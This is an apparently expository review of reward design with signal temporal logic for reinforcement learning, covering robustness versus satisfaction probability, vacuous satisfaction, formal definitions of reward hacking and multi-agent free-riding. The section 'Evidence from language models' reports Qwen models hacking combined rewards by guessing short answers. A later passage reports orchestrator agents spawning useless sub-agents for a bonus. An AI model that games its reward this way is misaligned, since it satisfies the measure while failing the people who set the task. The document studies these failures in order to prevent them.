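Suppose a drone must always stay at least 2 metres from the trees. Policy A takes a narrow, sheltered route and always passes 2.1 metres from the nearest tree, so its robustness is +0.1 in every run. Policy B takes a wider route that is exposed to the wind. In 60% of runs it stays 4 metres away and scores +2, but in the other 40% a gust pushes it to within 1 metre of a tree and it scores −1. Its expected robustness, the average over many runs, is

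0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8.

Training on expected robustness therefore favours B, which fails 40% of the time, over A, which never fails. If p is the satisfaction probability, then

expected robustness = p × (average margin of successful runs) − (1 − p) × (average depth of violation).

A policy can raise this number by succeeding more often, by succeeding by a wider margin, or by failing less badly, but only the first raises p. With B's scores of +2 and −1, a policy that succeeded in 37% of runs would still score higher than A. If successful runs scored +20, a success rate of 6% would be enough.

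A policy that meets the requirement more often can also have lower expected robustness, if its violations are deeper. Suppose policy C succeeds by 0.1 in half its runs and fails by 0.1 in the other half, so it averages 0. Policy D succeeds by 0.1 in 90% of runs but hits a tree in the rest, which scores −2, so it averages −0.11. C therefore has the higher expected robustness. Some designers would prefer C, because a collision is worse than a near miss, but then they want something other than the highest probability of meeting the requirement.

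*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* avoids maximising expected robustness because large margins could hide frequent violations. In its experiments, a cart, three robot arms and a robotic hand each had to move past one target and then past another on the opposite side, without going too far either way. A harder version also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. In most of these tasks, agents that received a robustness score at every step met the formula less often than agents whose reward came from a finite-state device, and the gap was wider in the harder version. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because the device also gave its agents a record of their progress, which the others had to infer from past observations. A variant of the device that ignored margins produced about the same satisfaction rates as the full version, but usually lower robustness.

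### What a high average guarantees

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) show in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* that a high average score does guarantee something about the satisfaction probability. A temporal behaviour tree combines STL formulas with instructions such as "first this, then that" or "at least two of these three". Its robustness is computed using minimum and maximum rules like STL's.

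The main part of the reward at each step is the change in the robustness of the trace so far. If the robustness goes from −5 to −3 and then to 1, the rewards are 2 and 4, which add up to the difference between the last value and the first. The policy can't affect the first value, so maximising the return means maximising the final robustness minus a penalty for breaking safety rules. This net score, U, is never above zero for a run that violates the specification.

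Let U* be the highest score any possible run can get, and suppose it is positive. Satisfying runs score at most U* and violating runs score at most 0, so

average U ≤ p × U* + (1 − p) × 0, and therefore p ≥ (average U) / U*.

The same argument works for plain robustness, or any other score that is never positive for a violating run. In the drone example, the best possible score is 2:

| Policy | Expected robustness | Guaranteed satisfaction probability | Actual satisfaction probability |
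|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | at least 5% | 100% |
| B | 0.8 | at least 40% | 60% |

Both guarantees are correct, but the policy with the better guarantee fails more often. The bound is weak unless the average is close to the best possible score, U*, and it guarantees nothing if the average is negative. To guarantee 95% satisfaction, a policy has to average at least 95% of U*. If a rare run could score 20, the guarantees for A and B would fall to 0.5% and 4% without any change to either policy.

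The guarantee is much stronger when outcomes are not random. Suppose each action always has the same result in the same state, there are finitely many actions, runs have a limited length, and a run with a positive score is possible from almost every starting state. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that every policy with the highest expected return then satisfies the specification with probability 1. The agent in effect chooses a whole run, and the best available run has a positive score, which only satisfying runs can have. Policy B could not arise under these conditions, because it depends on a gust that occurs in only some runs. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge that with random outcomes, a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin can outscore one that always succeeds by a small margin.

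This result is about the best policy, which training may not find. In one of their tests, a simulated point had to reach a target and keep away from hazards. The policies from 20 training runs satisfied the specification 64% of the time on average. Eight did so in at least 90% of test runs, and two never did.

Their main experiments also departed slightly from the theory, which uses the same discount factor in the reward and the return. The experiments used 1 in the reward and 0.995 in the learning algorithm. When they used 0.995 in both, so that the algorithm maximised exactly the return in the proof, the satisfaction rate on this task fell to 0%.

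### An argument that the two goals coincide

Jones and colleagues had argued in 2015 that for certain systems, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest satisfaction probability. Their proof covers formulas of the form "eventually ψ", with ψ short enough to check on their window of past positions. It makes three assumptions:

- The positions are grid cells, and the cells in a window always settle whether ψ holds.
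- Robustness has a lower and an upper limit.
- Windows closer to satisfying ψ, or further inside the set that satisfies it, are at least as likely to exceed any given robustness value.

The proof splits expected robustness into a part from successful runs and a part from failed ones, as in the formula for policies A and B. Its derivative with respect to p is the average margin plus the average depth of violation, which is positive. Jones and colleagues conclude that any policy that raises expected robustness also raises p.

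However, the derivative treats the average margin and the average depth as fixed while p changes. The three assumptions don't guarantee this, and a change of policy usually changes all three quantities. Suppose a drone must eventually enter a clearing. If it flies around a ridge, it always gets 0.1 metres inside the edge just before time runs out. If it flies over the ridge, it gets 2 metres inside in 60% of runs, but in the other 40% the wind stops it 1 metre short. This made-up example can meet all three assumptions, since margins grow towards the middle of the clearing. The route over the ridge has the higher expected robustness, 0.8 against 0.1, but the lower satisfaction probability, 60% against 100%.

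A higher robustness reward does mean the requirement is met more often if all policies have the same average margin when they succeed and the same average shortfall when they fail. This can also hold when policies with larger margins tend to succeed more often. In one of Jones and colleagues' tests, a robot had to enter a region and then stay out of it for a few steps. They trained one policy for satisfaction probability and another for robustness, and both succeeded in all 500 test runs, with average robustness of 0.23 and 0.26. They attributed the similarity to a link between margins and success in this task.

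Their practical case for robustness doesn't depend on the proof. Their patrol task showed that partial credit can help an agent find a satisfying policy much sooner. Robustness also helps when no policy can satisfy the formula. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of zero, so maximising that probability could produce any behaviour, while maximising robustness favours a policy that comes close to satisfying the formula.

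### Adding up the requirements

The bound fails if a run that violates the requirement can have a positive score. The weighted sum in Wang and colleagues' traffic jam example allows this. Their paper does not list the weights, so suppose each is 1 and there is no added constant.

This example applies the paper's formulas to two cars, using made-up numbers. One car parks 5 metres outside the zone that counts as "near the gap" and never reaches its destination. The other stops as required, waits for 3 of the 5 time steps allowed, and crosses.

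| Requirement | Parked car | Crossing car |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 5 | 0.5 |
| Reach the destination | −10 | 1 |
| Stop before the gap | 5 | 0 |
| Do not wait there too long | 5 | 2 |
| **Sum** | **5** | **3.5** |
| **Minimum** | **−10** | **0** |

The sum favours the parked car, mainly because of the stopping rule. A car satisfies this rule if it is outside the zone or if its speed soon falls to zero, and the robustness is the higher of the two values. The parked car gets 5 because it is 5 metres outside the zone. The crossing car has to enter the zone, where its score depends on the condition "speed at most zero". The margin of that condition is minus the speed, which is 0 when the car stands still and negative when it moves forward, so even a car that obeys the rule gets no more than 0 there.

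With these weights, a car scores higher by staying even further back. Each extra metre lowers the destination score by one point but raises the score for each of the two gap rules by one point. A car parked 20 metres outside the zone would score 5 − 25 + 20 + 20 = 20.

Which car scores higher depends on the distances and weights. If the destination were 50 metres further on, the car parked 5 metres outside the zone would score −45 and the crossing car would score higher. Doubling the weight on the destination would also put the crossing car ahead, with 4.5 against −5.

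A policy that always parked would average a score of 5 but have a satisfaction probability of zero. If the best possible score were 10, the bound would wrongly guarantee success in at least half of all runs.

The minimum ranks the two cars correctly, but no crossing car can score above 0, however much room it leaves, because "speed at most zero" never has a positive margin. The bound and the guarantee for predictable systems both require a possible run with a positive score, so neither applies here.

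Wang and colleagues' pictures from testing show the trained cars crossing through the open lane without a collision. The parked car is an example of what such a reward can favour, not a result that Wang and colleagues reported.

### Adding up the scores over time

At every step, Wang and colleagues also score a short record of recent steps, and the return is the sum of these scores. An agent can therefore get a higher return by staying close to a goal than by reaching it.

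Suppose a drone must eventually reach a site, and each step's reward is the robustness of the last five steps. The drone is hovering at a wall, 2 metres short of the site, with 100 steps left. If it stays there, it gets −2 a step, or −200 in total. The way around the wall takes 40 steps and leads away from the site at first. If the drone averages −15 a step on the way and then gets +1 for each of the remaining 60 steps, its total is −600 + 60 = −540. Staying at the wall gives a much higher total, although it violates the formula. Discounting favours staying even more, because the detour's low rewards come first. A single score for the whole run would rank the two correctly, with −2 for staying and +1 for going around.

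Tasks with two goals have a similar problem. Suppose a drone must eventually come within 1 metre of site P and eventually within 1 metre of site Q, 20 metres away. A drone that visits P, flies to Q and stays there satisfies the formula, but once its record no longer includes the flight from P, it scores min(1 − 20, 1) = −19 a step. A drone that hovers halfway between the sites never visits either, but it scores 1 − 10 = −9 a step, so it gets the higher return in a long run.

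Both cases are constructed, and Wang and colleagues do not report either.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's main reward does not have this problem, because it pays for changes in robustness. While the drone hovers at the wall, its robustness stays the same and it earns nothing. If it reaches the site, the robustness rises from −2 to +1 and it earns 3, however long the detour takes. (This assumes no discounting.)

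### Evidence from language models

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Li and colleagues who trained the robot arm) reports a failure much like the parked car in language models trained on maths problems by reinforcement learning. One reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other was 1 for a response of fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, on problems it had not trained on.

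| Reward used in training | At least one of four answers correct | Average length (tokens) | Responses both short and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Average of the two | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Minimum of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

When trained on the average of the two rewards, the model stopped working through the problems and only guessed. Both rewards measured something useful, but averaging them caused the failure.

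A simplified model in the paper explains why. In it, the policy either guesses or works the problem out. In one of the paper's settings, a guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time, so the two rewards add up to 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 on average. Working the problem out gives a correct answer 91% of the time but a short one only 10% of the time, for a total of 1.01. Guessing earns more because brevity is easier to achieve reliably than correctness. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their learning algorithm ends up guessing in such cases, even if it starts out favouring working the problem out. The proof covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives some reward for achieving just one of them.

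This proof does not cover the minimum, which gives no reward for a response that is short but wrong, but training on the minimum failed as well. Here the minimum is 1 for a short, correct response and 0 for anything else, so the last column of the table is also its average value. The model trained on the minimum scored 20.5%, while the model in the last row scored 33.2%. The average minimum was therefore higher for the better policy, but training on it did not find that policy. A long correct answer also gets the same 0 as a wrong one, so the minimum does not reward a model for getting problems right until its answers are short.

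These experiments involve neither STL nor teams. Their rewards are 0 or 1 instead of margins, and the researchers chose the second reward to test this kind of failure. The results support the idea that an easy requirement can crowd out a harder one, but they can't show how often this happens with robots.

The results also suggest that a designer can't rely on giving the easy reward a smaller weight to prevent reward hacking. In another test, the second reward was for a negative final answer, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on negative answers, Qwen3-4B got at least one of four answers right on 61.6% of problems, close to the 63.4% it reached with the correctness reward alone. With the same weights, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers almost every time, and its score was 4.0%, compared with 48.1%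 with the correctness reward alone.

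## Can a team satisfy the formula and still miss what was meant?

Suppose training overcomes all the problems in the last section, so that a policy earns more reward only by satisfying the formula more often. The result is then only as good as the formula. Take a plausible requirement for the wildfire team: "whenever a drone detects fire, two drones arrive within 60 seconds". For a ten-minute flight and a single fire, the STL version might be

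always[0,600] ( not (a drone detects fire) or eventually[0,60] (at least two drones are within 100 m of the fire) )

A team that responds to fires will sometimes arrive late and violate the formula, say in 10% of runs. A team that points its cameras at bare rock never detects a fire, so it never has to respond and satisfies the formula in every run. Training on satisfaction probability therefore favours the second team.

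Training on robustness can have the same result. Suppose "detects fire" means that the detector's confidence is at least 0.5, and the arrival margin is (100 − distance of the second-nearest drone)/100, with distance in metres. If the heat keeps the drones 80 metres from the flames, even a perfect response has an arrival margin of 0.2. The robustness of "if A then B" is the larger of B's robustness and the negative of A's robustness, so the responding team scores at most 0.2 while it has the fire in view. If the detector's confidence is 0.05 when a camera faces rock, the other team scores 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45.

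### Vacuous satisfaction

An "if A then B" requirement is satisfied vacuously when A never happens. Engineers know this problem from model checking, which tests a finite-state model of a system, such as a chip design, against a temporal-logic formula. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) gives the standard example, "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement", which is true of any model in which no request ever occurs, perhaps because of a mistake in the model. Vacuity is usually an accident in model checking, but reinforcement learning can produce it systematically, because avoiding A is often easier than achieving B.

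Much of the early work on detecting vacuity used a 2001 definition by Beer and colleagues, according to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). Under that definition, part of a formula is irrelevant to a model if replacing it with any other formula leaves the verdict unchanged. In the fire example, replacing "at least two drones are within 100 m of the fire" with "false" turns the requirement into "no drone ever detects fire". The team that looks at rock still satisfies it, so the arrival clause did not affect that team's verdict. The responding team violates the new formula as soon as it detects a fire.

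Drones move through continuous space, and no algorithm can verify such systems in general, so Dokhanchi and colleagues check recorded traces instead. For each "if A then B", their algorithm works out the period in which A can affect the verdict, then tests whether A was false throughout. When operators are nested, their time windows add up. For example, a longer formula might say

always[0,600] ( if a drone detects fire, then always[60,120] ( if the fire spreads, then eventually[0,30] a drone alerts the base ) )

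Here the algorithm checks two "if" parts: "a drone detects fire" from 0 to 600 seconds, and "the fire spreads" from 60 to 720 seconds. It reports any that is false for its whole period.

This check would catch the team that looks at rock, but it has limits as a defence against reward hacking:

- A forest without fires produces vacuous traces even if the team searches well.
- One detection is enough to pass, so a team could respond to a small fire beside the base and ignore the rest of the forest.
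- If the drones fly in tight formation, two of them are already close to any fire they detect. They satisfy the formula non-vacuously but search far less ground than they would if they spread out.

### Adding "and keep searching"

The designer could try to fix this by adding "and keep searching", but would then have to define searching in terms of measured quantities, for example by requiring a drone over every square kilometre at least once every ten minutes. The drones could meet that requirement with their cameras pointed at the horizon, or from so high up that smoke fills a single pixel. If the designer adds limits on camera angle and altitude, the drones could still fly fast enough to blur the image. Each new clause closes a loophole that somebody has thought of, as Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's clause against drift did for the cart-pole.

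A more basic difficulty is that an STL formula describes only the run that took place, while "the team searched" means roughly that the team would have found a fire if there had been one. If there was no fire in that run, the trace may not show whether the team would have found one.

In a simulator, the designer can start fires at random and replace "a drone detects fire" in the formula with "a fire is burning". Looking away from a fire then leads to a violation. However, four drones probably can't reach every new fire in a large forest within 60 seconds, so the designer has to relax the deadline. The designer also has to choose where the simulated fires start, and a policy can learn to search only the kinds of places the simulator uses.

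### Errors in learned predicates

The formula also depends on whether there is a fire and how far away it is, which the drones can't measure directly. A neural network estimates both from camera images. If the designer computes the reward from these estimates, the drones can get a higher reward by moving to places where the network's errors make the formula seem better satisfied than it is.

For example, suppose the distance estimates are right on average but can be off by up to 40 metres, depending on the viewpoint. A drone can choose among ten places to hover, all 120 metres from the fire. At one of them, the network estimates the distance as 80 metres. The drone's measured margin there is 100 − 80 = 20 metres, but its true margin is −20 metres. Training favours that place because it has the highest reward. The network's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in the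 places a trained policy chooses. Detection errors can also help the policy. If haze hides the flames from the detector, flying into haze works as well as looking at rock.

Robustness offers some protection, because errors smaller than the measured margin can't change whether the formula is satisfied. In this example, the designer could require an estimated distance below 60 metres. But this protection depends on a limit on the error at every viewpoint the policy might find, which is hard to establish for a neural network.

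Researchers have observed this kind of failure with learned rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model wrongly rewarded it. That reward didn't come from an STL formula, but a predicate computed from camera images could fail in the same way.

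A designer who trains in simulation can avoid part of the problem by computing distances from true positions. This isn't possible on real flights, and it doesn't help with a condition like "a drone detects fire", which is about the detector's output.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under a proxy reward, and J₂(π) its average return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

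J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. Although it gives nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

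The proxy that was safe for fixed choices becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is normal. Their main theorem says that on any set containing some policy and all slight variations of its action probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that the average return is a sum, over states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits. Unless two such sums always rise and fall together, some small change in the policy raises one and lowers the other. The theorem still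 holds if the set includes only policies close to the best one, or only almost deterministic policies.

According to an earlier proof, a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrected this result by adding a condition that rules out a degenerate case.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. But robustness depends on the whole trace, and Skalse and colleagues left more general settings to future work. If runs have a fixed length on a finite grid, the designer can include the trace so far in the state. The final robustness then depends only on the current state and action, so the theorem applies to policies that take the full trace as input.

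A simpler argument in the same paper also seems to carry over to policies with memory, although this extension is an inference from the proof, not a published theorem. The argument mixes policies and works for any score that is an average over runs, such as expected robustness or satisfaction probability. Suppose the same teams are best and worst under both the formula and the designer's purpose, with scores of 1 and 0. The team that looks at rock scores 0.9 on the formula but only 0.2 on the purpose. Now take a team that, before each flight, chooses to act like the best team with probability 0.55 and like the worst team otherwise. It averages 0.55 on both scores, so it falls below the team that looks at rock on the formula but above it on the purpose. The same construction works whenever the two scores, on this scale, differ for any policy. If the best or worst teams differ between the two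 scores, a hackable pair already exists.

The definition is very strict, because a reward counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even though training may never come across one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a designer would worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For the wildfire team, the base policy might be a fixed patrol route, and a trained team that found fewer fires than the patrol would count as hacking.

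*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem for learned models of how the world changes, such as a network that predicts the spread of a fire. On the same kinds of policy sets, any imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, apart from trivial cases. The paper also bounds how large this error can be. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 1 percentage point in total. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. If one policy's true return is more than about 0.83 higher than another's, the model can't rate the worse policy more than 0.83 higher. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest return is 100 and this limit rises to about 50, so a small prediction error can matter a great deal on long tasks.

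### How well people read and write formulas

If a formula can have loopholes, someone has to find them before training does. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL* (the title continues "Surprisingly Tricky Logic"), tested whether people can. They recruited 62 adults, including members of the public and formal-methods researchers. Each person judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. In each case, they saw a starting position and an STL specification for the blue team, and had to choose one of three answers:

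- every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game;
- no plan can satisfy it;
- some plan satisfies it but loses.

The average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who chose the first answer every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants did well on valid specifications but were wrong more often than right when a plan could satisfy the specification and still lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. This error is especially serious for a reward designer, because a team can learn to exploit a plan that satisfies the formula but loses. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 who rated themselves most familiar with the subject were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Presenting the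 formula as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy.

The participants were all new to the game and only judged formulas that others had written. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), by Greenman and colleagues, also tested how well people write formulas, using students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, participants were good at translating formulas into English but made many mistakes when translating English into formulas.

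Dokhanchi and colleagues analysed STL formulas that 20 people from a university and 10 from industry made with a graphical tool. Of 87 formulas, 5 were always true or impossible to satisfy, 9 contained a redundant part, and 5 had a part that could never affect the verdict. A program can find these faults, which affected 19 formulas (22%), without knowing what the writer meant. A formula that is logically sound but has the wrong meaning would pass all three checks, and so would "if a drone detects fire, two drones arrive".

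A separate survey shows how a small slip could ruin a reward. The requirement was that a car's speed should go over 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stay there for 20 seconds. One person with a background in logic wrote

eventually[0,30] ( if speed > 100, then always[0,20] (speed > 100) )

Every possible run satisfies this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment and the formula holds. If the speed is above 100 throughout, the formula holds from the start. Used as a reward, the formula would give a car that starts from rest a robustness of at least 100 whatever it did next, while a car that drove at a steady 110 would get only 10.

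### Machine translation

Another approach is to have a language model write the formula from an English sentence. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists typical errors by LLaMA 3-8B, a small language model already trained on pairs of English sentences and formulas. The model translated "remains less than 0.3" as "eventually less than 0.3", and it left out the condition "the reverse gear is engaged" from a braking rule. When asked for a temperature that rises above 30°C at some point between two and four hours, it added a clause requiring the temperature to stay above 30°C for those two hours. The paper classes this last error as redundancy, but the extra clause changes the meaning.

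RESTL trains the model further by reinforcement learning. Its reward is a weighted sum of four learned scores, which measure whether the formula has the right inequalities, whether its meaning matches the English, whether its length is close to a reference formula's, and how much its text overlaps with the reference. Fang and colleagues report that RESTL beat five other systems in both automatic and human evaluations. The general-purpose models among the five were GPT-3.5, an early-2024 version of GPT-4 and an early DeepSeek model, so the comparison doesn't show how RESTL would do against current models.

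The reward itself also has a weakness. If a formula uses "eventually" where the reference uses "always", it still has the right inequalities and the right length, and its text is almost identical. By the paper's definitions, it would get full marks on two of the underlying measures and nearly full marks on a third, so catching the mistake depends mostly on the score for meaning.

Newer systems include *ReasonSTL* (2026), which gives the language model tools and rewards its intermediate steps, and *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), which uses a feedback loop. But even a perfect translation of the fire requirement would keep the loophole, because the loophole is already in the English sentence.

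### Are formulas easier to check than rewards?

Supporters of formal specifications can reply that a formula is at least explicit, so people can read it, programs can test it, and its failures are easier to trace than those of a hand-tuned reward. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. They name reward hacking as a weakness of ordinary reward functions, and say that specifications are more expressive and concise and should produce behaviour that strictly matches the designer's intent.

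The evidence supports the claim about testing. Dokhanchi and colleagues' program found faults in more than a fifth of the formulas without running any system, and their trace check can identify which condition never came true. A hand-written sum of weighted distances has no "if" part to check. If the wildfire team looks at rock, a hand-written reward may show only a high total, while the trace check would report that no drone detected fire.

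The claim that people can spot a bad formula by reading it is much weaker. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, and none had tested this on anyone except the authors. Siu and colleagues' own results suggest the opposite, although they didn't ask people to judge hand-written rewards, which might be even harder to check. The promise that a policy will conform to the designer's intentions is also too strong, because satisfying a formula guarantees only what the formula states.

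Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs next to a specification, though they have not tested whether this helps. For the fire formula, one useful example would be a run that satisfies the formula while the forest burns and every camera faces rock.

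## What new ways of gaming the reward appear when there are several agents?

A team's designer has to combine the agents' scores into one reward or give each agent its own reward. Either choice creates incentives that a lone agent does not have, even if each agent's formula specifies exactly what the designer wants.

### Idling under a shared minimum

Suppose three drones must all keep clear of the trees, and the team's reward is the robustness of "for all drones, always clear", which is the lowest of the three drones' scores. If the drones score 0.2, 1 and 3, the reward is 0.2, and small changes in what the second and third drones do will not affect it.

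| First drone | Second drone | Third drone | Team's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| −5 | 1 | 3 | −5 |
| −5 | −4 | −4 | −5 |

In the second row, the other two drones have given up nearly all their clearance without lowering the team's reward. A small extra reward for saving energy would push them to do this if the shorter routes run closer to the trees, though the minimum alone would not. The lost clearance matters outside the simulator. Suppose that in real wind, a drone with a margin of 0.2 violates the requirement in 10% of flights, while one with a margin of 1 or more never does. If gusts affect the drones independently, the team in the first row meets the requirement in 90% of flights and the team in the second row in 0.9³, or about 73%.

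The last two rows show a worse problem. Once the first drone has failed badly, the others can violate their own requirements without lowering the team's reward, as long as they don't fail by more than it did. This is the same masking problem, but here the minimum hides the behavior of whole agents. These numbers are made up, but the incentive follows directly from the minimum.

### Free-riding when one success is enough

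The reward for a requirement such as "at least one drone reaches the site within 60 seconds" is the highest of the drones' scores instead of the lowest. If one drone always arrives, the rest can stay at base without changing the reward.

If arrival is uncertain, the others still have some reason to fly. Suppose each drone arrives in 80% of flights, independently of the others. The probability of satisfying the formula is then 80% with one drone, 96% with two and 99.2% with three. If each drone's reward is this probability, minus 0.05 for battery use if it takes off, the second drone should fly because it adds 0.16, but the third should not because it adds only 0.032. The third drone's staying on the ground is reward hacking only if the designer wanted something that the formula leaves out, such as a spare drone at the site.

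*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game of this kind. Two agents each decide whether to work. Both receive 1 if at least one of them works, but working reduces an agent's own reward by 0.4. An agent that works therefore gets 0.6 whatever its partner does, while an agent that idles gets 1 if its partner works and 0 otherwise. The game has two equilibria in which only one agent works. Perfectly rational agents also have a third, in which each works 60% of the time and neither works in 16% of cases.

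Qu and colleagues also observed free-riding in trained agents. In a grid-based cooking game, two agents shared a reward of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, but each lost 0.2 for its own movements. With a standard learning algorithm, training always ended with one agent avoiding movement while its partner did the work. They found the same pattern, though less uniformly, in a game of tag where two chasers share a reward whenever either one catches the runner. That reward is close to the requirement "at least one drone reaches the site". Agents scored well with the partners they had trained with, but the problem became obvious when Qu and colleagues swapped partners, because two free-riders together achieved little.

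Researchers had described "lazy agents" in cooperative learning much earlier, but with a different cause. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the example of two footballers who share a reward for goals. Once one of them shoots better, the other's attempts lower the team's average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves. The researchers saw this laziness in a task where two agents had to fetch objects through a single corridor. Even agents trained with their own method for dividing up the team's reward became lazy, unless the agents shared network weights. This is a failure to learn, not reward hacking, because the team would have earned more with both agents working. The idle drone in the earlier example does not reduce the team's reward, so better learning would not make it move.

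*Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) traces laziness to the shared reward, which also gives badly behaved agents credit for the good behaviour of others. Evidence from drones is less direct. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), the success rate of simulated teams with a shared reward fell sharply as the grid grew, and teams with individual rewards coped better. The paper attributes the drop to credit assignment, but a falling success rate does not show whether any drone was idle.

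Rewarding every agent when one succeeds doesn't always produce free-riders. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) gave each of four language-model agents a private number and asked the team for a sorted list of the four numbers. Every agent received the same reward if at least one of them submitted the correct list. Early in training, about half the teams had a member that never sent its number. By the end, about 80% of teams had settled into a routine where each agent broadcast its number once, and the trained teams solved 93% of new problems. The shared reward could correct the silent agents because a missing number made the list wrong. It can't correct an idle drone in the same way if a teammate has already reached the site, because the team is rewarded whether or not the idle drone moves. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might settle into a different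 routine.

### Clustering to satisfy a count

The counting operators that Zhao and colleagues introduced let a designer require that "every drone always has at least two neighbours within 10 metres". Suppose nine drones must watch three valleys, and the designer adds this requirement so that a crash never goes unnoticed. Three groups of three, one in each valley, satisfy it, but so does a single cluster of nine that leaves two valleys unwatched. In a 3 by 3 grid with 3-metre spacing, for example, the drones furthest apart are about 8.5 metres from each other, so every drone has eight neighbours.

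A true-or-false score is the same for both arrangements. If the score is instead the fewest neighbours any drone has, minus 2, the three groups score 0 and the cluster scores 6, so training favours the cluster, which leaves two valleys unwatched.

The designer can add the requirement that every valley always has a drone over it. The cluster then violates the specification, provided the scores for the two requirements are combined by taking their minimum. If they are added instead, the cluster can still score higher than the three groups. For example, if the coverage score is the number of valleys watched minus 3, the cluster gets 6 − 2 = 4 in total and the three groups still get 0.

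This example is constructed, since nobody appears to have trained a team on these operators yet. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports a similar failure with language models. Some systems have an orchestrator, an agent that starts sub-agents and divides the work among them. If the orchestrator's reward includes a simple bonus for parallel work, it may start sub-agents that do nothing useful. The paper lists this and free-riding among five kinds of reward hacking that recur in published work on such teams. In both cases, the reward depends on how many agents are present rather than on what they contribute.

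### Margins gained at others' expense

Giving each agent its own formula avoids free-riding on a shared reward, but it doesn't penalise an agent for harming the others. Suppose each car must always have at least 10 metres of free road ahead, and car A is about to merge near car B. A can pull in behind B, or cut in front and force B to brake.

| A's choice | A's margin (m) | B's margin (m) | Sum | Minimum |
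|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge behind B | 2 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Cut in front of B | 20 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 0.5 |

If A is trained on its own robustness, it cuts in front of B. Both cars still satisfy their formulas, so counting violations would not reveal the problem. But B has so little room left that if it brakes slightly late, it violates its formula and loses reward, while A's reward stays the same. A shared reward based on the sum or minimum of the cars' robustness would favour merging behind B here, but either one brings back the problem of agents being rewarded for what others do.

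Whether one agent can gain at another's expense also depends on how the formula is written. In the traffic jam that Wang and colleagues simulated, the distance requirement gives both cars in a pair the same margin, so a car that crowds another loses as much as the other car does. Under their limit on waiting time, however, a car that pushes into the gap first shortens its own wait and lengthens everyone else's.

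The cars are a constructed example, but Jha and colleagues observed a related problem when they rewarded each agent only for its own list of numbers. Sending a number then helped only the other agents. More and more agents read their teammates' numbers before sharing their own, many eventually stopped sharing, and the success rate was 13% instead of 93%. In a second task, where agents searched a maze and any of them could find the exit alone, individual rewards worked about as well as a shared one. The conflict appears when an agent needs its teammates' help but gains nothing by helping them.

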